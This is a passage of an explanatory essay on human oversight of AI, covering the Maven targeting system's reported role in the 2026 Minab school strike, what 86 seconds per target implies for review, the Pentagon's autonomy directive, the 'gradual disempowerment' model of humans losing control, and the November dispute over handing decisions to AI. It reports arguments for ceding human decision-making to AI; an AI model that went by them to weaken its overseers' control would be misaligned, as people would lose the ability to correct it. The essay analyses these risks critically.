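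Monitoring also works only if intervening late is good enough. In programming it often is, because people can test code before release and restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that the shift may be slower where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible. Someone has to consider such actions carefully before they happen, and military targeting consists largely of decisions about irreversible actions.

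### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

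The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Maven's part in this strike is much less certain. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than Bloomberg's reporting, since the officials named AI as one of four factors and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

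Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir's statement is compatible with most of what the officials said, because software can work as designed and still propose a school as a target if the images it uses are old. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

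The Pentagon opened its inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had called for the findings to be released. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

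The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that by September the American military had still not officially accepted responsibility. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had nonetheless tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An automated check might well detect an outdated image, but it would also give the same reviewers another machine output to trust.

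On the published evidence, Maven stayed within its role of proposing targets, and no one has reported that it resisted an order. If the officials' account is right, oversight failed before the launch, when people could still have refused the strike, and nobody could undo it afterwards.

### What 86 seconds per target means

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to an average of one every 86 seconds. Because this average measures only the pace of the strikes, it doesn't show how long anyone deliberated about a target or prove that the deliberation was inadequate.

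If one person reviewed every target, each got 86 seconds. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get over 14 minutes, and with a hundred, 2 hours and 24 minutes. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets weeks before the war, in which case the pace on the day is almost no evidence of how long those reviews took. An average would also not show whether a school got one minute and an airfield five hours.

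The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from the time a proper check takes and working out how many reviewers are needed. If a check takes an analyst three hours, 1,000 targets need 3,000 hours of work, or 375 people each working one eight-hour shift. With the actual number of reviewers, and how much of the checking they had done in advance, anyone could tell whether such checks were possible. It would also help to know what share of proposals the reviewers rejected, and whether it fell as the day went on, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

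More review time might not have saved the school. A reviewer who studies an outdated image for two hours can reach the same wrong answer as one who studies it for a minute, unless somebody uses the extra time to get a newer image.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard does not define "appropriate", which leaves room for a missile defence system that must react in seconds. It also applies to what the design allows, so a weapon can meet it even if the operator approves without thinking. The directive covers weapons more than the software that recommends where to aim them. If a person accepted Maven's recommendation and ordered the launch, a human formally made the decision, but the standard does little to test whether that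 person exercised any judgement.

### Gradual disempowerment

The accountant who stops reading the supplier agent's log can start again tomorrow. Kulveit and colleagues gave the name "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 to a process in which a whole society might not be able to. They contrast it with a sudden loss of control, and no AI system in it has to rebel or even disobey. The argument runs roughly as follows:

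1. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one of these roles after another, and organisations that refuse to use it fall behind.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens' work.
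4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.
5. Eventually people can't change course, because they have lost the economic and political power they would need to do it.

Every agent in this story could have bounded autonomy, with enforced caps and a working off-switch, but the owners don't use the switch because a competitor would gain if they did. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control like this as unintentional and involving many agents. It suggests that much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

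The strongest objection is that people would notice and react. The process is slow by definition, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume technology will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. There have been many interruptions in the past, from strikes to new laws. Americans already object to some of AI's physical infrastructure. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% opposed building a data centre in their community.

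Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this in the fourth step, since the influence of AI companies would weaken the political reaction. But that step holds only if the companies win nearly every time, in nearly every country that matters. The third step is sounder. Some oil states that raise little tax from their citizens also give them little say, although other oil states treat their citizens well. The argument therefore describes a pressure better than it predicts the outcome.

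Another objection is that the result is not bad, even if the steps are correct. Aristocrats lost relative power during the industrial revolution, and many of their descendants lived more comfortably than the aristocrats had. But the power passed to other people, who had reasons to keep the economy serving human needs. The comparison is reassuring only if whatever gains power this time also has reasons to do so.

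### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should deliberately give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. They compare this with driverless cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

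That comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they want. A good safety record justified letting Waymo's software do the driving while California kept authority over it. The state could still take the software off the freeways, and did so within days of a serious incident.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke up for human agency. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

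Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he calls letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. He would accept limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly, or where AI builds its successors without enough human supervision.

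He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. This is partly fair, since Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), and both companies sell agents that work with less and less supervision. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went somewhat further, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

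Amodei's critics were not satisfied. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February, for example, he had favoured handing AI the decisions on which people's lives and safety depend, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The February remark can fit his distinction if it concerns tasks such as driving. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover remains a reasonable inference from his writing. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects to the automation itself, on the grounds that nobody voted to replace people with machines.

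Driving a car is clearly a task and writing a country's constitution clearly isn't, but much of government consists of tasks, such as deciding who gets a benefit, whom to inspect or which building to bomb. Officials could delegate these one at a time, each for a good reason, until AI was governing in practice without anyone having chosen that. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry expect something like this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball called it a consensus because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

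Amodei concedes that some tasks affect who is in control when he makes an exception for AI that builds AI. Anthropic says Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. A more useful test than the type of task might be whether the people in charge could still do the work, or at least judge it, without the AI, and whether they ever reject its proposals. No published figure shows how often people rejected Maven's proposals.
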